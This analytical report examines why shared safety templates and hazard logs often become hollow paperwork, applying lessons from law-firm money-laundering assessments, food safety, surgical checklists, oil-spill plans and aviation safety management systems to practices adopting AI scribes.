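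**A signed form can give false comfort.** A practice usually cannot switch its scribe on until someone has signed the assessment. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document with this role an "enabling device". It lets work begin, and people may assume that completing it has dealt with the risk. The organisation can then be worse off than if it had no document. Partners with a signed log can tell a worried doctor that the practice has already covered the problem, whereas they might have stayed wary of the scribe if they knew they had assessed nothing. Hutchinson and colleagues offer this as theory and do not measure how often it happens.

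**Nobody updates the master copy.** The engineer's contract ends, the supplier releases a new version, and a hundred practices still have the old log. Even if somebody corrects the master, the correction has to reach every copy, including those that practices have renamed or printed. In Horsley's organisation, 28% of the documents were out of date. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives one reason why this happens in the building industry, which is that companies find it easy to add requirements, especially after an incident, and difficult to remove them. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that no longer matched the work but was "still there". The model log will therefore tend to get longer as it goes out of date.

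### Fifty sites and one missed hazard

Even if everyone who uses a shared template reads it carefully, they can all miss a hazard that the template omits, a weakness that individual assessments don't have.

Suppose 50 sites face the same hazard. If each looks for it independently and has a 20% chance of missing it, ten sites miss it on average. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.2⁵⁰, or about one in 10³⁵, so at least one site is practically certain to find it. If all 50 instead copy a template whose expert author has a 5% chance of missing the hazard, the average number of sites that miss it falls to 2.5. But there is now a 5% chance that all 50 miss it, and a 95% chance that none do.

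The template is better for a patient at one of these practices. If there were 100 such hazards, each site working alone would overlook about 20, and each site using the template about five. But the template's users would all overlook the same five, whereas sites working alone would overlook different ones. A manager who compared logs with a neighbour using the same template would be reassured to see that they matched, because both would omit the same hazards.

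The 40 sites that find the hazard on their own do nothing for the other ten unless they can tell them. With a channel for reporting local finds, one discovery is enough for everyone. The channel can rescue the template too, provided its users still look around. Suppose each site with the template has just a 10% chance of noticing a hazard that the template missed:

| Arrangement | Average number of sites that miss the hazard | Chance that all 50 miss it |
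|---|---|---|
| Each site looks for itself and tells nobody | 10 | Practically zero |
| Each site looks for itself and tells the rest | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| All copy the template and nobody looks further | 2.5 | 5% |
| All copy the template, look a little and tell nobody | 2.25 | 0.03% |
| All copy the template, look a little and tell the rest | About 0.01 | 0.03% |

A little looking alone barely reduces the average number of sites that miss a hazard, and a reporting channel would not reduce it if nobody looked. Together they cut the average from 2.5 sites to about 0.01. A template that discourages looking would weaken this protection. If each site's chance of noticing a missed hazard fell from 10% to 2%, the chance that all 50 sites missed it would rise from 0.03% to 1.8%.

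In practice, busy people often don't report the hazards they find. If only one in 20 of those who found a hazard reported it, the 50 sites working independently would still have an 87% chance of producing at least one report. If the sites used a template that had missed the hazard, and each had only a 10% chance of noticing it, that chance would be 22%. A consortium that relies on a template therefore needs much easier reporting than one whose members all do their own assessments.

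The calculation also assumes that practices are independent, which is generous because they read the same supplier documents. It covers only hazards that an attentive person on site has a fair chance of seeing, not the rare errors that need pooled testing.

### What a hollow document looks like

Each way of emptying a template tends to leave traces, though most of them can also have an innocent cause:

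| What went wrong | Sign to look for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answers discouraged looking | Near-identical text and no hazards particular to the site | The sites use the same product in much the same way |
| The author was not the user | Staff cannot describe the controls that they are supposed to carry out | They follow the control but don't know its official name |
| The practice wrote for an inspector | Entries for equipment, patients or features that it does not have | It is about to add them |
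| The signature replaced the decision | No refusals, delays or changed settings after any assessment | The product suits everyone as it comes |
| Nobody updated the master copy | Old version numbers, or a named person who has left | The practice made the change and forgot to record it |

Text comparison is the easiest of these checks to run, and also the easiest to misuse. Two practices with the same scribe and record system ought to describe the product identically, and penalising them for it would lead to pointless rewording. The consortium should compare only the parts that depend on the site, such as who checks the notes and what happens on a busy day. A regulator has taken notice of law firms' near-identical risk assessments for similar reasons. A manager can do a quick version alone by replacing the practice's name with a neighbour's and checking whether every sentence would still be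 true. If so, the log contains nothing specific to the practice.

An absence of refusals is weak evidence of empty paperwork at one site, but much stronger evidence across a group. A practice that assesses one scribe and adopts it unchanged may have chosen well. But if each honest assessment had even a 5% chance of leading the practice to reject the scribe, switch off a feature or exclude some consultations, the chance that 100 practices would all adopt it unchanged would be about 0.6%. If all 100 members of a consortium do so, their assessments are probably not affecting their decisions.

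Staff interviews are more useful when they ask what people do, because asking a doctor to name control number seven only tests memory. An interviewer can test the control itself by asking what the doctor does with a draft when the next patient is already waiting. The answer may also reveal a better control than the template's.

### Testing the controls themselves

*Culture follows structure*, by the health safety investigators at HSSIB, defines safety assurance as checking whether controls work, "honestly, not to produce comfort". A site can pass every check on its records even though its controls don't work. *Compliant on Paper*, a blog post by BSI, which sells certification audits, describes five faults at industrial sites that were all "fully compliant on paper right up until someone looked". In one case, the log recorded weekly checks of an emergency washing station, but the station's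 condition was inconsistent with weekly checks.

The most direct way to test a control that depends on someone noticing errors is to plant some. A colleague acts out ten short consultations with each doctor, puts one wrong dose or invented symptom into each draft, and counts how many the doctor corrects. This must be done in test records, away from real patients. A practice with nine doctors would have 90 planted errors. About nine would get through if the doctors miss one in ten, as at the careful practice in the earlier example, compared with about 36 if they miss four in ten, as at the rushed one. Even a small practice can see that difference. Doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

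Unlike a check of procedures, this test can expose means–ends decoupling. Doctors may follow the practice's rule to review each note and still miss the errors, because reading a fluent draft is a poor way to find them.

A consortium can also plant an error in its own template, such as a harmless row about a feature that the scribe does not have, and count how many members delete or question it. If 70 logs out of 100 come back with the row intact, at least 70 practices have not adapted that part of the template. This works only once or twice, and the consortium should then tell members what it did and remove the row from every copy so that no irrelevant entry remains.

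Drills test what people do when a control has to work quickly. Without one, a hazard log can list "suspend use and review affected notes" for years before anyone discovers that the practice can't identify the affected notes. To run a drill, the practice manager could announce one morning that the scribe's new version has been inventing allergies, and ask the staff to stop using it and list every note it has drafted since the update. Within an hour the practice would learn whether the part-time doctor gets the message, whether anyone has the authority to stop the scribe, and whether the record system can produce the list.

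A consortium can estimate how common hollow assurance is by visiting a random sample of its members. If 30 of its 100 members have hollow logs and it visits ten, the chance that it visits none of the 30 is about 2%. If only ten members have hollow logs, that chance rises to 33%. Ten visits are therefore likely to reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a less common one.

Visits also don't show how people work when they aren't expecting anyone. Provan and Rae give the example of road crews who maintain water pipes. Even the company's own managers have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, so the crew always knows they are coming. For an AI scribe, software records can partly solve this. If the system stores the times when a draft appears and when the doctor saves it, the practice can check an ordinary day from last month. If a doctor saved a long note four seconds after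 the draft appeared, they did not read it carefully. A note saved without changes is weaker evidence of careless reading, since the draft may have been right.

### When AI writes the documents

Copied text used to be easier to recognise because rewriting it took time. A practice manager can now give an AI model the practice's name and address and get a fluent hazard log in minutes. The log may not share a sentence with any other practice's, and it may include plausible remarks about the local population that nobody has checked. Looking for near-identical wording or missing local detail is therefore no longer a reliable way to detect empty paperwork. Asking staff to describe the controls, and checking whether assessments ever lead to a changed setting, still works as well as before.

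At least one large professional firm has already let AI-generated errors into an assurance document. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave Australia's employment department an assurance review of the system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review contained references to nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, noticed the errors. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. One case cannot show how common the problem is, but here a paying client with specialist staff published the review without spotting the errors. A small practice would be less likely to spot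 such errors, particularly an invented control, which has no footnote to look up.

AI also creates a less visible version of the shared blind spot. If 50 practices each ask the same model what could go wrong with a scribe, they will get 50 differently worded answers that probably overlook many of the same things. By the earlier calculation, this is close to copying one template, but anyone comparing the logs will think they are seeing 50 separate assessments. Asking the same model to check the result gives little protection against what it missed the first time.

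An AI assistant is more useful for asking questions than for answering them. It could ask the practice manager who reads the drafts and when, and record "not known" where the manager is unsure, so that the gap stays visible. It could also search a log for contradictions, such as a named safety officer who is not on the staff list, or a version number that differs from the one in the supplier's latest notice. A consortium can test such a checker by planting 20 known contradictions in sample logs and counting how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

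A consortium could also have a model read all 50 members' logs and pick out hazards that appear in only one or two of them. Busy members would then not have to remember to report those hazards separately. They would still have to notice each hazard and log it, and someone would have to ask the other members whether it exists on their premises too.

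## What happened when other regulated sectors gave organisations templates?

Regulators and safety agencies gave organisations ready-made safety documents long before AI scribes went on sale, and some later checked what organisations did with them. The longest series of figures comes from law firms in England and Wales.

### Law firms and money laundering

Money launderers use law firms because a house purchase or a new company can make stolen money look ordinary. Since June 2017 the law has required firms that do such work to write two kinds of risk assessment. The firm-wide assessment describes how criminals might use the firm, given its clients, services, locations, transactions and ways of dealing with people. The client and matter assessment covers one client and one piece of work, and helps the lawyer decide how thoroughly to check the client and the money.

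A firm-wide assessment is much like a medical practice's hazard log, which someone writes once and then revises. A client assessment is more like a doctor's check of each draft note, because a busy professional has to repeat it for every job.

In March 2019 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) asked 400 firms for their firm-wide risk assessments. All of them replied, but 83 did not comply with the law, 43 because they had left out a required area of risk and 40 because they had sent a different document. Of the 400 firms, 64% had used a template. The SRA found these assessments generally weaker, and thought that too many firms had copied and pasted without considering their own risks. The SRA also noticed that 135 assessments had recent dates, which suggested that some firms had written theirs only because they had been asked for them.

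Legal Futures' *7,000 firms to face AML check over compliance concerns* reported that the assessments were of lower quality "as a result" of the templates, whereas the SRA had said only that template use and lower quality went together. A firm with no compliance specialist is probably more likely both to download a template and to assess its risks badly, so templates could look harmful even if they helped every firm that used one.

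The SRA's release gives no separate compliance rates for firms with and without templates, but its totals are enough to work out a minimum rate for template users. About 256 of the 400 firms used a template. Even if all 83 failures came from those firms, two-thirds of the template users still met the legal requirement.

The SRA responded with guidance, a checklist and its own template, which drew on what it had learned from the firms' versions. It also planned to ask 7,000 firms to confirm that they had an assessment. Some firms confirmed in January 2020 that they had one, but had to write it when the SRA later asked to see it.

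The SRA's *Client and matter risk assessments* describes inspections of 30 firms in 2023. Of these, 28 had a process for assessing clients or matters. Yet the inspectors found no written assessment in 47% of the files they opened, in a minority of cases because the work had only just begun. Firms had properly completed 77% of the assessments that existed, so only about 41% of the files held a proper assessment.

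Twenty of the firms filled in templates by hand. Inspectors found some forms that listed services the firm did not offer, and others that used the same standard text for every transaction, which "discouraged analysis of risk". The SRA again published its own template, after asking 13 firms and four consultants for comments, and issued a formal warning to the profession. It also said it would consult on fixed fines for firms that failed to do the assessments.

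### Did the new template work?

The template seemed at first to have worked very well. In the year to April 2023, SRA reviewers had judged 51% of client and matter assessments ineffective. The SRA's *Anti-Money Laundering Annual Report 2023-24* put the figure at 12% for the following year, and suggested that the review, the warning and the template had been effective. However, 19% of the 3,048 files had no assessment. Together, these figures mean that about 71% of files held an effective assessment.

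A year later, the share of assessments that were ineffective was back up to 39%, according to the SRA's *Anti-Money Laundering Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Another 16% of files had a missing or incomplete assessment, so about 51% of files held an effective one. The passage that gives the 39% does not mention the previous year's 12%.

The newest figures are better. Rose (2026), in *AML compliance improving but solicitors still fined £2.6m*, reports the results for the year to April 2026, which this table sets beside the two previous years:

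| SRA checks, year to April | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms assessed | 512 | 833 | 966 |
| Firms judged non-compliant | 23% | 32% | 22% |
| Firm-wide assessments judged compliant | 52% | 47% | 60% |
| Files with no client or matter assessment (from 2025, including inadequate ones) | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Files with no check on the source of the money, where reported as required | 25% | 10% | 9% |
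| Files with no evidence of the client's identity | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The template can't explain the fall to 12% and the return to 39%, because it was available throughout the second year. Enforcement can't explain both changes either, because it increased in both years. The SRA doubled its inspections, reviews and other contacts with firms from 273 to 545 in the year of the fall, then increased them to 935 the next year, when the assessments apparently got much worse. Cases that ended in a sanction or warning rose from 47 to 78 and then to 151.

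Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 27-point difference between the two years either. Files from the same firm tend to resemble one another, but even a cautious calculation that counts each firm as a single observation attributes only about four percentage points to chance. The number of files reviewed per firm hardly changed. The SRA's totals work out at about six per firm in the first year and seven in the second, although it says that it typically reviewed four to eight and then ten to twelve.

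The remaining possible explanations are which firms the SRA chose and how its reviewers judged them. The SRA selects firms partly by risk, so each year's group may differ from the last. Its reviewers also seem to have become more critical, at least of firm-wide assessments. In desk-based reviews, they criticised the treatment of transaction risk in 16% of these assessments in the year to April 2024 and 49% the next year, although the share they judged compliant stayed at about 43%. If reviewers also became stricter about client assessments, that could explain much of the jump to 39%, but the SRA has not published the criteria needed to check this.

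The SRA's comparisons between years also need care. Its 2025 report says that the share of compliant firm-wide assessments rose from 43% to 47%, but the previous report gave the earlier figure as 52%. The 43% matches the earlier year's figure for desk-based reviews alone. Between the two years, the share for desk-based reviews was flat and the share for inspections at firms' offices fell from 60% to 53%.

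Firms' tailoring of templates showed even less change. SRA reviewers told firms to tailor their firm-wide assessments in 92 of 483 cases in the first year and 151 of 814 in the second, which is 19% both times. Many of these assessments consisted mostly of specimen text. In its reports for both years, the SRA nevertheless said that firms were getting better at adapting templates.

The latest year's improvement is more convincing because it appears in several measures at once. The number of firms without any firm-wide assessment fell from 19 to six. The SRA credits its supervision, guidance and awareness work. But fines also came to £2.6 million, up from about £560,000 two years earlier, so the effects of templates and penalties still cannot be separated. Nearly seven years after the SRA published its first template, 40% of firm-wide assessments still fall short.

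Comparisons may soon become harder because a new supervisor may count differently. *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority expects to begin supervising some lawyers before the end of 2028.

### Food businesses and the South Wales butcher

Food law requires small businesses to produce something closer to an engineer's safety case. They use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method food scientists developed for astronauts' meals. A business lists what could go wrong at each step, identifies the steps where control is essential, sets a limit for each (such as a cooking temperature), and keeps records to show that it stays within the limits. A factory that makes one kind of pie can do this fairly easily, but a café with 40 dishes and two cooks can't do it the way the factory does.

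From January 2006, European law required nearly all food businesses to have procedures based on these principles, but allowed small businesses to keep theirs simple. A few months earlier, the Food Standards Agency had launched a pack called Safer Food, Better Business. Its designers did the hazard analysis in advance and turned it into short sheets on cross-contamination, cleaning, chilling and cooking. Each sheet gives the cook instructions, the reasons for them and steps to take if something goes wrong. It also has space for the business to write how it does the job in its own kitchen.

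The pack includes a diary, which someone signs each day to confirm that staff have made the opening and closing checks. Otherwise the business mainly records problems, such as a broken fridge, and what it did about them. Every four weeks the manager looks back for recurring problems. Recording mainly problems takes less work than writing down dozens of normal temperatures, and it gives staff less reason to invent readings. A manager can still falsify the daily sign-off by signing a month of pages in one sitting.

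It is hard to know how much illness the pack has prevented. It was introduced alongside a new legal duty, the agency paid councils to coach businesses in using it, and a public hygiene-rating scheme followed in 2010. These measures could also explain any fall in food poisoning after 2005.

There is better evidence on how small food businesses understand compliance. *Enforced self-regulation, prescription, and conceptions of compliance within small businesses* (Fairman and Yapp, 2005) found that owners tended to think they were complying if they had done what the inspector asked at the last visit. They seldom assessed their own hazards between visits. A prepared pack suits such owners because it gives them specific instructions, but they may rely on an inspector to notice anything the instructions leave out.

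In September 2005, 157 people in South Wales, most of them schoolchildren, fell ill with E. coli O157, a bacterium that can destroy the kidneys. One of them, five-year-old Mason Jones, died. The source was cooked meat that John Tudor & Son, a butcher in Bridgend, had supplied to schools.

The microbiologist Hugh Pennington led the public inquiry, which reported in 2009. He had led the investigation of a 1996 outbreak in central Scotland, which killed at least 17 people and also began at a butcher's. After that outbreak he recommended HACCP for food businesses and licences for butchers, and governments introduced licensing. The Bridgend butcher therefore had a HACCP plan, and council inspectors had visited repeatedly, but children still ate contaminated meat.

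Pennington concluded that the butcher had failed to clean properly, failed to keep raw meat apart from cooked meat, and falsified records. The bacteria most likely spread through a vacuum-packing machine that staff used for both raw and cooked meat. An inspector had seen only one machine in use, and accepted the explanation that a second was away for repair. The inquiry also criticised the plan itself, and the council for not checking it closely enough against what happened at the premises.

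The outbreak shows the limits of any document when its owner is willing to lie. It is not evidence against the Safer Food, Better Business pack, because the butcher's plan was not one of those packs. Better wording would not have kept the raw meat out of that machine, but an inspector who arrived without warning and asked an employee to pack some ham might have discovered the practice. Pennington recommended that inspections normally be unannounced, that inspectors always talk to employees, and that councils keep a copy of each business's plan on file.

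A central body can also spread a lesson that one business learned from a serious failure. In 2011 the Food Standards Agency issued guidance that businesses should never use the same vacuum packer for raw and ready-to-eat food, though each butcher still had to buy the second machine.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a template for a conversation in which the team goes through 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the theatre. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, everyone gives their name and role, and a nurse confirms that no sponge is missing.

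*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

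These are very large effects for a paper checklist, and the study had no comparison group. The hospitals may have been improving anyway, and staff may take more care when they know that researchers are counting complications. Besides handing out the checklist, each hospital had a local team that introduced it over a week to a month, fitted it to the hospital's routines and trained the staff. Haynes and colleagues also measured whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so the work itself changed in a way that could have helped patients.

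Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported almost universal use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

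The uncertainty ranges around these results are more informative than the lack of significance. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out an effect as large as the near-halving in the eight hospitals, but not a reduction of 10% or 15%, which would still save many lives across a province. For complications, the data rule out a reduction of much more than 10%, while the earlier study found a fall of over a third. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

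In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because staff were not really using it. Ticking the items does not prevent complications unless the team does what they call for, and a whole hospital needs time and training to learn to do that. Atul Gawande, who had led the development of the checklist, made similar points and added that three months was too short and that the study could easily miss a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

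This defence has some direct support. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the checklist before the first cut in every case. But the observers saw them carry out an average of four of the 13 items, and no team completed all of them.

If Leape is right that the checklist works only when hospitals use it with enthusiasm, it can still be a useful tool. But the Ontario result is still the best forecast of what a government would get by making the checklist compulsory and counting the forms, which is a reason against simply requiring it.

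A later programme in South Carolina was voluntary. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) found that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme. At the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. The programme included coaching and team training as well as the checklist. Selection probably makes the programme look more effective than it was, since hospitals that volunteer and then finish may be improving for other reasons. Among the law firms, selection probably had the opposite effect and made templates look worse than they were.

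### The oil companies' walruses

Small organisations copy because they lack time and specialists, but organisations with plenty of both also do it. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the BP well it was drilling leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A congressional committee then compared the spill-response plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, all of which the federal regulator had approved.

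Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing that June, told the companies' executives that the plans had different coloured covers but were about 90% identical in content. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for about three million years. Three gave a telephone number for the same turtle expert, who had died in 2005. The companies had used the same consultancy. A later presidential commission found that someone had copied part of BP's wildlife list from government web pages without checking whether the animals lived in the Gulf.

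Most of the overlap was probably reasonable, because the companies drilled in the same sea and would have called on the same contractors for boats and skimmers. The references to walruses did no damage themselves, but they showed that no one at four companies or at the regulator had checked whether that page applied to the Gulf.

The serious failure was in the plan's technical-looking figure for recovery capacity. BP listed equipment rated to recover more than 490,000 barrels of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that skimmers had collected about 3% of the oil that escaped. That was roughly 150,000 barrels in nearly three months, less than a third of the plan's listed capacity for one day. Like the Alaskan plans that Clarke studied, BP's plan stated a capacity that no one had demonstrated in such conditions. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, admitted at the hearing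 that the industry was not well equipped to deal with a spill of that size.

The shared plans had also left all five companies without equipment ready to cap a blown-out well at that depth. That July, four of them agreed to fund such a system together, at an initial cost of $1 billion. The shared equipment was much more valuable than the shared text, and engineers could test it.

### What separated the useful templates from the empty ones

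The useful templates left spaces that only the organisation could fill, and the answers affected what staff did next. *Completing your firm wide risk assessment*, by two of the SRA's supervision managers, Kalia-Hona and Eaton, fills in the regulator's template for an imaginary firm in West Yorkshire. Individuals make up 92% of the firm's clients, its average transaction was £365,000, and it treats any purchase above £600,000 as high risk. A lawyer there who opens a file for a £700,000 house therefore knows to check the funds more closely. The sentence "we consider large transactions to be high risk" would fit any firm in the country and would not help the lawyer decide whether this purchase needs closer checks.

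Even this model answer contains some filler. It describes a firm with a high turnover of clients, only 8% of whom return, but lists as a safeguard that staff develop "very close relationships with all clients". A reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing two slides. An AI scribe's hazard log could have the same flaw if it listed doctors' familiarity with their patients as a safeguard at a practice where temporary doctors see half of them.

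It also helped when firms could stop work until the form was complete. The SRA found that some firms' software prevents lawyers from working on a matter until they have checked the client's identity. It blames some breaches on systems that let money arrive before anyone has made the checks. Software that blocks work may be one reason why so few files lack evidence of identity, although identity is also the easiest check to understand. A lawyer who gets a passport has nearly finished the job, but one who gets a bank statement still has to find out how the money got into the account.

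When a step is compulsory, people may produce the required document without thinking about it. In each of the SRA's last two annual reviews, lawyers had collected evidence about the source of the money but not scrutinised it in 18% of files, even though the number of firms failing the overall assessment fell sharply between the reviews. Similarly, if software required a doctor to tick a box marked "reviewed" before saving an AI scribe's draft, the doctor could tick it without reading the draft.

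The last difference was whether anyone checked the document against the work. In the year to April 2025 the SRA referred 135 firms for investigation because client assessments were missing from their files, and 111 of those firms had a process that staff were not following. A reviewer who read only the firms' policies would have missed this. The Houston observers found the same kind of gap by looking at operations, and Pennington's inquiry found it by looking at a butcher's premises.

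The SRA found more compliant files at law firms that regularly reviewed their files. Overall compliance was also higher at firms whose independent audit had included client files than at firms with no audit, though nearly a third of the audits the SRA saw at inspected firms had not included any files. The SRA's *Report shows more AML action driving improvements* found that firms whose compliance officers had taken extra training were almost 50% more likely to comply. Careful firms probably do more of all these things, so the figures do not show how much a careless firm would gain by starting.

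The cost need not be high. The SRA allows two small firms to audit each other, as long as the people responsible for the controls do not audit their own work. Two medical practices that use the same scribe could do this too. Each could send a doctor to the other for an afternoon to watch colleagues check drafts and to compare the hazard log with what they see. The practices would first have to agree how to protect patients' confidentiality. The visiting doctor would also need to look for hazards that a shared template had missed.

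## What have safety programmes for small operators achieved?

Regulators in several industries now want small operators to routinely look for hazards, check whether the controls work and correct the ones that don't, as two medical practices do by private agreement when they audit each other. Such a routine is usually called a safety management system (SMS). A successful programme gets operators to adopt an SMS, changes how their staff work and reduces injuries. There is plenty of evidence on adoption, some on working practice and very little on harm.

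### Charter airlines in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, divides an SMS into safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion (*Safety Management System (SMS)*, 2026). In a charter firm with two aircraft and four pilots, the policy would be the owner's signed commitment, which names the person accountable for safety. Risk management starts before the firm first flies to a mountain airstrip, when someone works out what could go wrong there and sets limits, such as a ban on landing when the runway is wet. Safety assurance, which has a narrower meaning in aviation than assurance has for AI, is the later check on whether pilots kept to that limit and whether it was strict enough. Promotion means training the pilots and telling them what the checks found. A hazard log for an AI scribe covers only the risk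 management part of this.

Large US airlines already needed a safety management system (SMS) under a 2015 rule. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter airlines, air-tour firms and some manufacturers. That added almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers, according to the National Business Aviation Association, or NBAA (2024). In Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026), Mike Ott of the NBAA's safety committee says that 54% of the charter and commuter operators have two aircraft or fewer but must follow the same regulations as an airline with more than 130,000 employees.

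The FAA's rule scales mainly by letting each operator decide how elaborate its system should be. A two-aircraft firm could discuss hazards informally and record them in a notebook, while an airline needs a department and a database. Only firms in which a single pilot does all the safety-related work get formal exceptions. The FAA accepted that parts of its proposal were "impractical or illogical" for these firms, according to *Member Update* (2024) from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses. *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* (Gilbert, 2024) notes that such a pilot does not need a confidential system for reporting hazards, since the only person to report to is the pilot. But the pilot still has to assess hazards such as a mountain airstrip and check whether any limit set in response works.

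The FAA also gave existing operators 36 months to comply instead of the 24 it first proposed. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) confirmed in August that the deadline was still 28 May 2027. New operators must have an SMS before the FAA certifies them.

According to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes*, an existing operator complies by submitting a declaration, and the FAA does not have to accept its safety management system (SMS) first. Under the FAA's (2026) guidance for inspectors, the declaration needs only the firm's name, certificate number and address, a statement that it has developed and implemented an SMS that meets the rules, and a senior manager's signature. A firm could therefore buy a manual, change the name on the cover and declare itself compliant. Amanda Ferraro, a safety consultant quoted by Business Aviation Insider,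 warns that such a firm will fail an inspection because the FAA will check whether it does what its manual describes. She expects a firm that is new to the subject to need six to 12 months to set up an SMS.

It is unclear how many operators are ready. In August Business Jet Traveler reported that most had not yet said they would meet the mandate. But in a survey by a helicopter and vertical-flight association, just under half of the 77 respondents said they already complied, and about a quarter had only just begun or had not started (Hill, 2026, *Over 25% unprepared or just starting to prepare for 2027 SMS mandate*). Firms that answer such a survey are probably better prepared than those that ignore it, and some may run an SMS without having declared it. In April one airline described itself in a press release as one of only nine commuter operators with a confirmed SMS (quoted in Gollan,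 2026, *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system*).

The evidence on working practice is mostly testimonials. Marcela White, co-owner of a Houston charter company that has had an SMS for 16 years, told Business Aviation Insider that departments now talk to one another more. White also described how the company sent a flight to an airport with better weather after explaining why to the passenger, though a careful company might have done that without an SMS. White thinks the benefits take years to appear, so it is much too early to look for an effect of the 2024 rule on accidents.

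### Canada's longer experience

Canada was the first country to require SMSs in aviation, and its major airlines have needed one since 2008, as Werfelman (2017) reports in *New Push for SMS*. In 2017 a parliamentary committee recommended extending the duty to air taxis and other commercial operators. The government has not done so, and more than 90% of commercial operators remain exempt, according to the TSB's *Safety Management* (2025). The TSB is the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents. It gives these totals:

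| Canadian operators, 2010 to June 2025 | SMS required? | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines with larger aircraft | Yes | 90 | 13 |
| Aerial work, air taxi and commuter operators | No | 766 | 221 |
| Flight training units | No | 319 | 21 |

The SMS may have little to do with this striking difference. The figures are raw counts, not rates per flight or per hour flown. Airlines fly with two pilots between well-equipped airports, whereas an air taxi may land on a gravel strip or a lake. Airlines would therefore probably have been safer per flight even without an SMS. A fairer test would compare small operators that have adopted a voluntary SMS with similar ones that have not. Many small operators have tried to build one, often with too little money and expertise, but the regulator, Transport Canada, does not monitor whether these voluntary systems work.

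The TSB criticised safety management in 27 aviation investigations over the period. Of these, 17 involved operators that were not required to have an SMS, and the other ten presumably involved operators that were. West Wind Aviation, a regional carrier in Saskatchewan, had an SMS. In December 2017 one of its aircraft took off from the remote community of Fond-du-Lac with ice on its wings and crashed, and one of the 25 people on board later died. Investigators found that the airline and some of its crews had known the de-icing equipment there was inadequate, but nobody had recorded the resulting hazard in the SMS.

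Ships and railways have the same problem. Over five years, the TSB investigated nine accidents and incidents on vessels whose SMS met international requirements but had failed to identify, assess or reduce a hazard. Federally regulated railways have needed an SMS since 2001, but the TSB says they have yet to demonstrate that it reduces risk. It has also found that freight railways do not always use their SMS when they change their operations, which is when a risk assessment would help most.

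A small operator may also be unable to make use of an inspection. In May 2013 an air ambulance helicopter crashed at night shortly after take-off from Moosonee, Ontario, killing all four people on board. Transport Canada had inspected the operator often and in detail. When it found faults, it relied on the operator to plan and carry out the corrections, although the operator had never shown that it had the processes to manage safety. The TSB (2026) concludes in its latest review of the recommendations from the crash that this approach "was not well matched to the capabilities of the operator". A medical practice with no safety officer would be in a similar position if an inspector asked it for an action plan on its AI scribe. It could probably write the plan, but would still lack safety expertise.

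The TSB wants the government to require formal safety management from every commercial operator, and operators that have an SMS to demonstrate that it works. Its findings suggest that requiring formal safety management without this demonstration would produce many more systems like West Wind's.

### Why accident counts settle so little

Workplace death rates are often higher in industries dominated by small firms, but an accident at any one firm is rare, as MacEachen, Breslin and colleagues (2008) note in *Effectiveness and implementation of health and safety programs in small enterprises*. Owners therefore seldom see the risk for themselves, and researchers have trouble measuring whether a programme has reduced it.

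Suppose a charter firm flies 800 hours a year and firms like it have one accident per 100,000 hours, an invented but plausible rate. Such a firm would average one accident every 125 years. Its chance of going 20 years without an accident is 85%, compared with 73% for a firm that is twice as dangerous. A clean 20-year record is therefore almost no evidence of how well a firm's SMS works.

Counting accidents across the whole industry helps researchers detect only large effects. If 1,850 such firms flew the same hours, they would have about 15 accidents a year between them. Researchers would then need a little over three years of records on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting that an SMS had halved the accident rate. For a 15% reduction, which would still save lives, they would need more than 40 years on each side, and new aircraft and better weather forecasts would change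 the accident rate over that time anyway.

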